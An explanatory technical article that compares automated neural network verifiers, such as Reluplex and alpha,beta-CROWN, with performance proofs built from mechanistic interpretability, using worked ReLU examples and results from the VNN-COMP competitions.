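# Automated neural network verifiers compared with proofs built from understood mechanisms

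## Deciding what to prove: a region of inputs or performance over a distribution

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. There are two ways to do this for trained neural networks. One uses a verifier, a program that takes a network and a property and searches for either a proof of the property or a counterexample, an input that violates it. A verifier works directly on the network's numbers and doesn't require an explanation of why they produce the right answers. In the other, researchers work out which algorithm the network has learned and build a proof on it. The two approaches differ in the resources they require and the size of network they can handle. They also tend to prove different kinds of statements.

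### What a network is, and why passing tests proves little

A trained network is a fixed function from one list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, to another, so the same input always gives the same output. The network is arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training sets the weights and biases. Much of the work on verification concerns networks whose nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the answer with the largest logit is usually the prediction.

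Transformers, the networks behind language models, also contain attention layers. For each position in a sequence, an attention layer computes weights that sum to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of information from the other positions.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early paper on verifying ReLU networks, use an example small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

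f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 0.5, the hidden neurons have the values 0.5 and 0, and the output is 0.5. Under the paper's printed equations, the output equals the input only when x is zero or positive, although the paper describes the two as always identical. For x = −1 the output is 1, so the network computes the absolute value. Testing it on a million positive numbers would reveal no failure.

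A test shows how a network behaves on only one input. The same paper illustrates this limit with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judge this insufficient for the networks, which accept a continuum of inputs and could give a wrong advisory between two tested points.

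### Two forms of theorem

Write f for the network. A verifier typically aims at a region property:

For every input x in a region R, the property P(f(x)) holds.

A proof built from a reverse-engineered mechanism has so far aimed at a global performance bound:

For inputs x with correct answers y drawn from a distribution D, the expected score E[s(y, f(x))] is at least b.

Here s is any scoring rule. If it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is the accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) state the bound in this form in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* and use accuracy throughout their main experiments.

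The absolute-value network illustrates both. If R is all numbers from −1 to 1 and P is "the output is at most 1", the region property is true, but it doesn't cover x = 5, where the output is 5. Now suppose the task is to return the input unchanged and D is uniform from −1 to 1. The network succeeds on the positive half, so its accuracy is 0.5. One can prove any bound b up to 0.5, but the bound doesn't show that the failures are the negative numbers.

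A region property does not constrain the network outside R, and a single counterexample inside R makes it false. A bound on accuracy covers the whole distribution but allows errors on a share of up to 1 − b, and those errors can fall anywhere. The small transformer that Gross and colleagues study has to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, so it has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A proof of 95% accuracy would allow about 839,000 wrong answers.

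A result of one form can sometimes be converted into the other. If a verifier proves that the network answers correctly throughout several non-overlapping regions, the sum of those regions' probabilities is a lower bound on accuracy. If there are finitely many inputs, each with nonzero probability, an accuracy of exactly 1 means that the network is correct on the region containing all of them. It is hard to cover enough of the distribution in the first case and to reach an accuracy of 1 in the second.

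A random sample can estimate a network's average performance with little computation, so why prove a bound on it? Filan's 2025 interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* discusses two motives. The first is to guard against rare inputs on which a model behaves very badly. Filan pointed out that overall accuracy is the wrong quantity for this purpose, since a model that fails disastrously once in a million inputs still scores 99.9999%. Gross replied that his proofs divide the inputs into cases, bound the worst result in each and then combine the cases by weight. The same method can therefore weight dangerous cases heavily, or require no failures at all, although the resulting bound may be much worse. Gross's second motive has less to do with safety guarantees. A short proof of a good bound is hard to fake, so it can serve as a measure of how well a person or an automated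 system has understood the network.

### Sound, complete, tight and short

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if it settles every query given enough time. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound, but it would never prove anything. Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex, as an algorithm, is both sound and complete, but completeness doesn't limit how long a query can take.

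Relaxation accounts for much of the computation saved in either kind of proof. It replaces an exact function or set with a simpler one that contains it. In the absolute-value network, with x between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron takes values between 0 and 1. If we ignore that both neurons depend on the same x, their sum could be anything from 0 to 2. That range is valid because it contains all the true outputs, which run from 0 to 1, but it is too loose to prove that the output is at most 1. Tightness is how close a proved bound comes to the true value. For performance bounds, Gross and colleagues measure it as b divided by the true score, so 1 is perfect.

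The remaining quantity is the length of the proof. Gross and colleagues divide a proof into two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain computation, for any weights, returns a lower bound on the model's true expected score. The second is the record of running that computation on the model's actual weights. The argument is short compared with the record, so they use the amount of computation as the proof's length and report it both as a count of arithmetic operations and as a rate of growth with the size of the model and input. This length reflects the time needed to check the proof and excludes the time a researcher spends finding it.

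At one extreme, a trivial proof shows that accuracy is at least 0, which is true by definition and therefore uninformative, but takes no computation. At the other, an equally trivial proof runs the network on every possible input and obtains the exact accuracy. Gross explained to Filan that between these extremes, the best provable bound rises in a straight line with the number of inputs tested. Running the network on half the inputs can prove an accuracy of up to 50%, and so on until the bound reaches the true accuracy. None of this requires understanding the network, so a compact proof has to beat this line by a wide margin.

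The exhaustive run takes about a minute for the largest-of-four task, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. Five numbers give about 1.07 billion sequences and ten give more than 10¹⁸, so the method quickly becomes impractical. The inputs in a region of real numbers can't be listed, so a verifier has to reason about whole sets of them at once.

### Recovering the algorithm from the weights

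Katz and colleagues assumed that people cannot understand the structure of a large network well enough to reason about it by hand, and concluded that verification must be automatic. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make that structure comprehensible by working out from the learned weights what algorithm the network runs. Gross and colleagues found, for instance, that their small transformer gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. Such knowledge can shorten a proof by showing which distinctions between inputs matter and which parts of the computation can be bounded crudely.

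Researchers often state such findings in terms of a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour. The standard way to test the claim is patching, in which the researcher runs the network, replaces the activations (computed values) of components outside the circuit with chosen values such as zeros or averages, and checks whether the behaviour remains. If it does, the circuit appears to be sufficient for the behaviour. However, patching tests only particular inputs and replacement values, and others might break the behaviour.

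### Regions need not be small

Gross and colleagues contrast their global bounds with earlier work that verifies local robustness, meaning that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one given input. Most verification in practice is local, but verifiers also accept larger regions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the annual competition's query format, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The input condition can be any union of boxes, where a box sets a lowest and a highest value for each input. A box can be as wide as the input space.

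The ACAS Xu networks are the usual example. Each has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles that fix its bearing and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each has 300 ReLU neurons and five outputs, one per advisory (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and selects the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, φ1 to φ10, for these networks. The table lists six of them. Its fourth column is the volume of each property's input region divided by the volume of the box in φ7, which spans the full range of all five inputs.

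| Property | Requirement | Inputs that range widely | Share of input space | Result with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ7 | No strong turn if vertical separation is large | All five | 100% | Timed out |
| φ8 | Clear of conflict or weak left, after an earlier weak left | Distance, both speeds | 0.1% | Counterexample |
| φ6 | Clear of conflict if the intruder is far away | Distance, bearing, both speeds | 0.05% | Proved |
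| φ1 | Clear-of-conflict score stays under a threshold if the intruder is distant and slow | Both angles | 0.02% | Proved for 41 of 45 networks |
| φ3 | Never clear of conflict if the intruder is dead ahead and approaching | None | 0.0000025% | Proved for all 42 networks |
| φ5 | Strong right if the intruder is near and coming from the left | None | 0.0000006% | Proved |

Only φ7 covers the whole space. Several others are wide in some directions and very thin in the rest. For example, φ6 allows almost any distance, bearing and speed but fixes the intruder's heading to within 0.005 radians. These regions are still very different from small balls around a single point. The 2017 software timed out on φ7, but later verifiers have finished that query. Some newer benchmarks cover the entire space. Kaulen and colleagues include a set of control problems with two to six inputs in which a safety condition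 must hold at every state within stated bounds. Its proposers note that most other benchmarks examine only a small neighbourhood of a data point, or part of the space.

The reason for that habit is mostly computing time. Over a small region, many ReLU neurons receive only positive or only negative inputs, and each of these acts as a linear function. As the region grows, more neurons become unstable, meaning their input can have either sign, and the verifier may have to consider both cases for each. In one of the robustness tests that Katz and colleagues ran on an ACAS Xu network, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, about 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1. Proof time doesn't depend only on the region's size, since φ5 took over five hours on one network, while the larger region of φ3 took about eleven minutes per network on average. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness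 at all inputs at once, but succeeded only for small networks, because this requires two copies of the network and so twice as many neurons.

Covering the input space is far harder for images because they have so many inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. One competition benchmark lets each input vary by 1/255 of its range in either direction. The resulting box fills at most about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible pictures, so verifying such boxes one by one will never cover it.

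A proof also requires that someone can state the right answer. For images close to a labelled photograph, the label supplies it. An arbitrary array of pixels often has no right answer, whereas the designers of a collision-avoidance system can say what it should do about a distant, slow intruder. Performance bounds similarly require a scoring rule and a distribution that someone can write down. The task of finding the largest of four numbers, with every sequence equally likely, easily meets this requirement.

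## Certifying a region by propagating bounds and splitting cases

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show every main step of a modern verifier's calculation:

A = ReLU(x)
B = ReLU(x − 0.5)
y = A − B

The region is all x from −1 to 1, and the property is y ≤ 0.6. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0.5 because A and B grow together. The true maximum is 0.5, so the property holds. A verifier has to prove this from the weights by finding a valid upper bound on y of at most 0.6.

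Queries about classifiers take the same form. To show that the right answer always has a higher logit than some other answer, the verifier adds a final layer that subtracts the other answer's logit from the right answer's, and proves that the difference stays positive.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes z = Wh + c, where W holds the weights and c the biases, and the verifier already has a range for every entry of h. Write μ for the midpoints of those ranges and r for their half-widths. Then

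midpoints of z = Wμ + c
half-widths of z = |W|r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends of each range. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the cost at about two ordinary runs of the network.

In the example, x has midpoint 0 and half-width 1. The input to A has the same range, [−1, 1]. The input to B has midpoint −0.5 and half-width 1, so it lies in [−1.5, 0.5]. After the ReLUs, A lies in [0, 1] and B in [0, 0.5]. The output has midpoint 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and half-width 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which gives −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1.

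The upper bound of 1 doesn't prove the property. It combines A = 1, which happens only at x = 1, with B = 0, which happens only when x is at most 0.5. As with the absolute-value network, the calculation ignores the fact that the neurons share an input. The half-width formula loses this information because it adds the half-widths even when the layer subtracts.

This looseness builds up over many layers, but training can reduce it. Gowal and colleagues added the IBP bound to the training objective, starting with a radius of zero and slowly raising it, and the networks adapted so that the bound became much tighter. They reported verified error, which is the share of test images for which no proof of a correct and stable answer exists. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they cut it from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05% at a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,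 it was still 67.96% at a radius of 8/255. IBP alone is usually too loose for a network that someone else has trained in the ordinary way.

### Bounding a ReLU with two lines

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the neuron's input rather than by two constants, so it keeps some of the dependence that IBP discards. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known version.

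Let l and u be the lowest and highest possible inputs to a ReLU. A neuron with l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 is linear and needs no relaxation. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of the ReLU. The graph bends upward, so it never rises above that line. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin and is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

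For A, with l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. For B, the lower line is α(x − 0.5). Zhang and colleagues derive similar pairs of lines for smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. Verifiers also extend the idea to transformer attention layers.

### Substituting backward to the input

The verifier now works from the output back to the input. To bound the output from above, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's values. The verifier collects the terms and repeats the replacement until it has an expression in the network's inputs alone, Σw_i x_i + k. If each input x_i can differ from a centre value by at most ε, the maximum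 of this expression is its value at the centre plus ε Σ|w_i|.

In the example, A has weight +1 and B has weight −1, so

y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α

For x between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most

|0.5 − α| + 0.5 + 0.5α

The two occurrences of x have merged into one term, where they can partly cancel. IBP had no opportunity to do this.

How much they cancel depends on α. CROWN's default is α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. For B, u is 0.5 and |l| is 1.5, so α = 0 and the upper bound on y is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, no better than IBP's. The default's lower bound on y is looser than IBP's. A's lower line has slope 1 and B's upper line is 0.25x + 0.25, so y ≥ 0.75x − 0.25 ≥ −1, while IBP gives y ≥ −0.5. Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals, but not on every query. Since both are valid, a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

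The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier needs a range for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. It can find these ranges by treating each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network and running the same backward substitution. Zhang and colleagues report that the total computation for m layers of n neurons grows as m²n³. In 2018 their program could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

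### Optimising the slopes

The default slope minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For B, that area is 0.125 with slope 0 and 1.125 with slope 1. But area is only a guide, because an error at one value of x may matter for the property while a larger error elsewhere doesn't. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. For B that slope is 0.25, which gives a bound on y of 0.875, better than CROWN's default. But in Zhang and colleagues' larger tests, CROWN's default certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

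Since every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, the verifier can search for the best one. This is α-CROWN. It treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. In the example the bound is 1 − 0.5α for α up to 0.5 and 1.5α beyond that. Starting from 0, gradient steps raise α until it reaches 0.5, where the x terms cancel completely:

y ≤ 0·x + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75

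The bound is valid at every step of the optimisation, so stopping too soon only makes the bound looser. A large network has a slope for each unstable neuron, and the verifier can also optimise separate slopes for bounding the ranges of the hidden neurons.

The result, 0.75, is still above 0.6.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

No choice of lines can give a tighter bound than 0.75 here. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest convex region that contains its graph is a triangle, with the upper line as one side and the two arms of the ReLU as the others. (A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.) At x = 0.5, A's triangle allows A to be as high as 0.75, although its true value is 0.5, and B's triangle allows B's true value of 0. These values give y = 0.75. Any method that uses only these two triangles must allow for this point.

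The bound is loose because the relaxation treats the neurons separately, although both depend on the same x. Each point on A's upper line is a mixture of the line's two ends. At x = 0.5, the height of 0.75 comes from mixing 25% of A's value at x = −1, which is 0, with 75% of its value at x = 1, which is 1. The same mixture for B would give 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and y would be only 0.375. The separate triangles allow A's mixed value to be combined with B's actual value at x = 0.5. Relaxing the two neurons jointly would require the same mixture for both and lower the bound to 0.5, but joint relaxations take more computation.

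Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers. Many seemingly different methods, including CROWN and several that start from a dual form of the optimisation problem, all approximate the best bound obtainable when each nonlinear function has its own tightest convex relaxation. They computed that bound exactly for a range of image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time, and found it only slightly better than the bound from a fast existing method.

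To estimate how far the provable radius fell below the true robust radius, they ran an attack, which uses gradient steps to search for an input that changes the decision. The distance at which an attack succeeds is an upper limit on the true radius. It was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the best relaxation could prove. A weak attack can explain part of such a gap. But the relaxation also fell well short when they compared error rates, for which they had exact answers on some networks, so much of the gap comes from the relaxation.

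A reply, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), shows that the limit is specific to the triangle. It introduces a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time, and its fast algorithm gives a tighter bound than the best one possible with triangles. This doesn't help in the two-neuron example, where each neuron's input is x and so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be smaller than its triangle.

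### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

Another way to improve on 0.75 is to split the query into cases. Once the verifier assumes that an unstable neuron's input is positive, or that it is negative, the neuron no longer needs a relaxation. Every input falls into one of the two cases, so proving the property in both cases proves it for the original query.

Split on the sign of A's input, which is x itself.

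When x < 0, A = 0. B's input lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so B = 0 as well, and y = 0.

When x ≥ 0, A = x with no relaxation error. B's input now lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Here u equals |l|, so the default slope is 1, and

y ≤ x − 1·(x − 0.5) = 0.5

The larger of the two cases' bounds is 0.5, which equals the true maximum and proves y ≤ 0.6, even though B is still unstable in the case x ≥ 0. A proof rarely has to settle every neuron's sign, because it only has to remove enough error to bring the bound within the threshold.

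The quality of the bounds determines how many cases the proof needs. Suppose the verifier uses IBP and keeps halving the interval of x. The pieces [−1, 0] and [0, 0.5] need no further splitting. On a piece of width w between x = 0.5 and x = 1, IBP can prove only y ≤ 0.5 + w, so each piece must be no wider than 0.1. Repeated halving gives eight pieces of width 0.0625 there, for a total of ten, whereas linear bounds needed two. IBP's bound stays loose even when the neurons' signs are fixed. For x from 0.5 to 1, the bounds on each neuron are exact, but IBP subtracts B's lowest value from A's highest and gets an upper bound of 1.

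### Carrying a split as a multiplier

The split on A was easy because it also halved the input interval. Deeper in a network, the condition that a neuron's input is positive can restrict the network's inputs to an irregularly shaped part of the input box, and plain bound propagation can't use that shape. Splitting on B while leaving the range of x at [−1, 1] is a small example of this problem.

When x − 0.5 ≥ 0, B = x − 0.5 exactly, and substitution gives

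y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) = 1 − 0.5x

This reaches 1.5 over [−1, 1], which is worse than the bound before the split. The maximum occurs at x = −1, which this case excludes. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note more generally in *Closing the Loop* that a neuron split may fail to tighten linear bounds when the propagation ignores the condition the split imposes.

The remedy in β-CROWN, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, is to add the condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

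y ≤ 1 − 0.5x + β(x − 0.5)

Within the case, x − 0.5 is never negative, so the extra term can only raise the right-hand side and the bound stays valid. Outside the case, the term is negative and lowers the values that made the bound loose. With β = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound falls from 1.5 to 0.75. When x − 0.5 < 0, B is zero and the corresponding bound is y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 + β(0.5 − x). Raising β from 0 to 0.5 lowers this bound from 1 to 0.75.

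The verifier optimises the slopes α and the multipliers β together by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed ranges of the hidden neurons, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program, the standard but slower tool for such problems. If the verifier also optimises the ranges, it can find a tighter bound than that linear program.

Multipliers also let the verifier recognise impossible cases. Since 0.75 isn't enough, both cases of the split on B need a further split on A. One of the four resulting cases requires x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and x < 0, which no number satisfies. Plain CROWN doesn't detect this. It computes y = 0 − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 − x, bounds it by 1.5 over [−1, 1], and has no neurons left to split. With multipliers β₁ for x < 0 and β₂ for x − 0.5 ≥ 0, the bound is

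y ≤ 0.5 − x − β₁x + β₂(x − 0.5)

Setting β₂ = 1 + β₁ cancels x and leaves a bound of −0.5β₁. This bound falls without limit as β₁ grows, which can only happen if the case contains no inputs. Plain CROWN with neuron splits is therefore incomplete unless a separate solver checks for impossible cases. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with neuron splits is sound and complete.

### The branch-and-bound loop

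Branch and bound organises the cases. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original query, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a bound for it.
2. If the bound proves the property, close the case.
3. Otherwise, find the input at which the bound is worst and run the real network on it. If the network violates the property there, report a counterexample and stop.
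4. If it doesn't, choose an unstable neuron or an input to split, and add the two new cases to the list.

When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property. If it has to stop earlier, the worst bound among the open and closed cases is still a valid bound on the output.

Li, Song and Li (2026) point out in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* that finding the input in step 3 takes almost no computation. The verifier already has a linear function of the inputs, so it sets each input to one end of its range according to the sign of its coefficient. With the default slope, the example's first bound was y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which is highest at x = 1. The real network gives 0.5 there, so x = 1 is not a counterexample and the verifier has to split.

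Much of the recent progress has come from processing many cases quickly. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness queries for a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per query. An earlier branch-and-bound verifier that solved linear programs examined about 1,000 cases per query, took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36% of queries. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per query, took 118 seconds on average and timed out on 3%. The earlier verifier's figures came from its developers and were not rerun on the same machine. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. This makes it faster overall to examine far more cases with a method that needs less computation for each.

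### Why the number of cases can explode

Each split turns one case into two, so n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The verifier never has to check most of these combinations, because it settles cases early or finds them impossible. However, no known method guarantees this for every network, and there is a strong theoretical reason to expect none will.

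Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the evidence is the sign of every neuron's input at that counterexample. Once the signs are fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly check whether any input with those signs violates the property. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

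To see why verification is this hard, consider how a small network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies all of m clauses, each of which joins three terms with "or", as in "p or not-q or r". Represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The example clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + (1 − q) + r))

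which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the three terms add up to at least 1. An input of 0.5 stands for neither true nor false, so the network also needs a reward for inputs at the two ends. The absolute-value network ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), applied to z = p − 0.5, supplies it: over the permitted range it reaches its maximum of 0.5 only at p = 0 and p = 1. Add up the outputs for all the clauses and variables. The total can reach m + n/2 only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output always stays below m + n/2 could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT problem.

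This network needs only m + 2n ReLUs, so a network doesn't have to be enormous to be hard to verify. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks with narrow input regions often have few unstable neurons that matter. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists case trees with sizes of only 163 to 2,535 for five image classifiers.

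### Keeping the case tree small

The choice of neuron to split can change the size of the tree considerably. In the example, splitting first on A took three bound calculations, one for the original query and one for each case. Splitting first on B, with the range of x left unchanged, took seven.

BaBSR, a widely used rule, estimates with little computation how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses those estimates to shortlist candidates, then computes bounds for each. On the CIFAR-10 queries above, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut β-CROWN's average from about 510,000 cases to 208,000. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate two levels of splits near the top of the tree, where a poor choice affects everything below it. They solved up to 57% more queries on some benchmarks.

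Li and colleagues instead split the neuron whose relaxation causes the most error at the worst input from step 3. In their example, one neuron has the range [−2, 18] and another has [−4, 4]. A rule based on width would split the first. But if the worst input gives them the values 8 and 0, their upper lines are too high by 1 and 2, so splitting the second removes twice as much error.

A split can occasionally make a bound worse even when the verifier accounts for the split's condition, because the slopes change along with the ranges. Ren and colleagues found that in α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on the methods above, between 96.6% and 99.9% of the steps down the tree kept or improved the bound, depending on the network. Since bounds rarely get worse, the researchers make several splits at once and skip computing the bounds in between, which cut average verification time by 17% to 30%.

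A cutting plane tightens the relaxation by adding a linear inequality that every real computation of the network satisfies but some relaxed points violate. In the example, A ≤ B + 0.5 is always true, because shifting a ReLU's input by 0.5 changes its output by at most 0.5. The relaxed point with A = 0.75 and B = 0 violates this inequality, so adding it lowers the bound from 0.75 to 0.5 without any split. Here the cut is so close to the property that finding it amounts to solving the problem, but in a deep network, useful cuts can relate hidden neurons far from the output. α,β-CROWN includes two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

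Its developers added another, Clip-and-Verify, in 2025. According to the description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, it removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the ranges of the hidden neurons. In the split on B, for example, if the verifier uses x ≥ 0.5 to shrink the range of x to [0.5, 1], A becomes stable and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. For x < 0.5, the range becomes [−1, 0.5], A's upper line becomes (x + 1)/3, and y is again at most 0.5. The split on B now needs only three bound calculations. The developers report that Clip-and-Verify reduced both problem size and running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

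### Choosing a method

| Method | Bound on y in the example | Computation | What favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1 | About two runs of the network | A network trained for IBP, or a need for quick first ranges |
| Linear bounds, default slopes | 1 | One backward substitution per neuron or output | Many queries with comfortable margins |
| Linear bounds, optimised slopes | 0.75 | Repeated substitutions | Queries that narrowly fail with default slopes |
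| Linear bounds with input splits | 0.5 after one split | Grows very quickly with the number of inputs | A handful of inputs and a wide region |
| Linear bounds with neuron splits | 0.5 after one split | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons | Many inputs, ReLU neurons, and few unstable neurons that matter |

Each case in an input split is an ordinary box, so all the ranges tighten and the verifier needs no multipliers. Input splits also work with any activation function the verifier can bound, but they scale poorly with the number of inputs. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network once gives 32 boxes, whereas halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image gives 2³⁰⁷². A verifier can choose to split only the inputs that matter most, but in an image the relevant variation may be spread over hundreds of pixels. Input splitting can also go on forever if the true extreme value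 lies exactly on the threshold. Neuron splitting in a ReLU network always ends, because the number of sign combinations is finite.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the query to a mixed-integer solver, a general-purpose program that represents each unstable neuron's sign with a variable equal to 0 or 1 and runs its own search over the cases.

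How much splitting helps depends heavily on the network. Wang and colleagues compared the share of images that different methods could prove robust. On one MNIST network, linear bounds with default slopes proved 1% of the images robust, taking a tenth of a second per image. Adding neuron splits raised the share to 70.5%, at about 21 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 76.5%. On a CIFAR-10 network of a different design, linear bounds alone proved 24.1% and splitting raised this to 24.8%, which attacks showed was the maximum possible.

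A user rarely knows in advance which situation applies, so it makes sense to try the fastest methods first. The verifier NNV, for example, first samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries a loose relaxation and a tighter one, and uses exact analysis only if these fail. A query with a wide margin may then finish in seconds, and the slow case search runs only on the queries that need it.

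## Judging a verifier's reach and its answers

A verifier answers a query with "proved", a counterexample, or "unknown", which includes running out of time. A counterexample is the easiest to check, because anyone can run the network on it. "Proved" covers every input in the region, so no single run can confirm it. "Unknown" means the verifier could not determine whether the property holds. The property may be true but the bound slightly too loose to prove it, or it may be false but the search missed a counterexample.

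Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark called ReluSplitter in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It rewrites a network so that more of its neurons are unstable but its output stays the same for every input. The property being checked is therefore true of both versions or of neither, but a verifier may prove it for the original and time out on the rewritten one.

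Unknown answers also make it harder to summarize how robust a network is. For the same competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers trained to be provably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One of the CIFAR-10 networks classified 85.37% of the images correctly. At a radius of 2/255, the verifier proved 60.28% both correct and robust and timed out on 14.33%, so the true share of correct and robust images could be from 60.28% to 74.61%. For a network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255, the verifier left only 1.32% undecided, but that network classified only 57.74% of the images correctly.

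The share of queries that a verifier solves is another separate measure, because it counts counterexamples as well as proofs. On one set of 180 image queries in 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 85%, with 22 proofs and 131 counterexamples. The verifier therefore performed well, but mostly by showing that the networks lacked the properties being checked.

### What the competition measures

VNN-COMP is the broadest comparison of verifiers. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, although each team chooses the type of machine and its tool's settings. A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with its own time limit, and the whole set is limited to six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, gets nothing for "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

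So one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. A tool that guesses gains points on average only if it is right more than 15 times in 16, provided the organisers catch its mistakes.

The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted to include, and nine extended ones. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,567 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. The 2026 competition had 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 points out of 2,400. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

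α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries in 2026, or 94%. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple helps to show where the difficulty lies. It runs an attack and then tries linear bounds, first with default slopes and then with optimised ones, but never splits a query into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Attacks therefore account for most of the counterexamples, while most of the proofs need something stronger than a single set of linear bounds.

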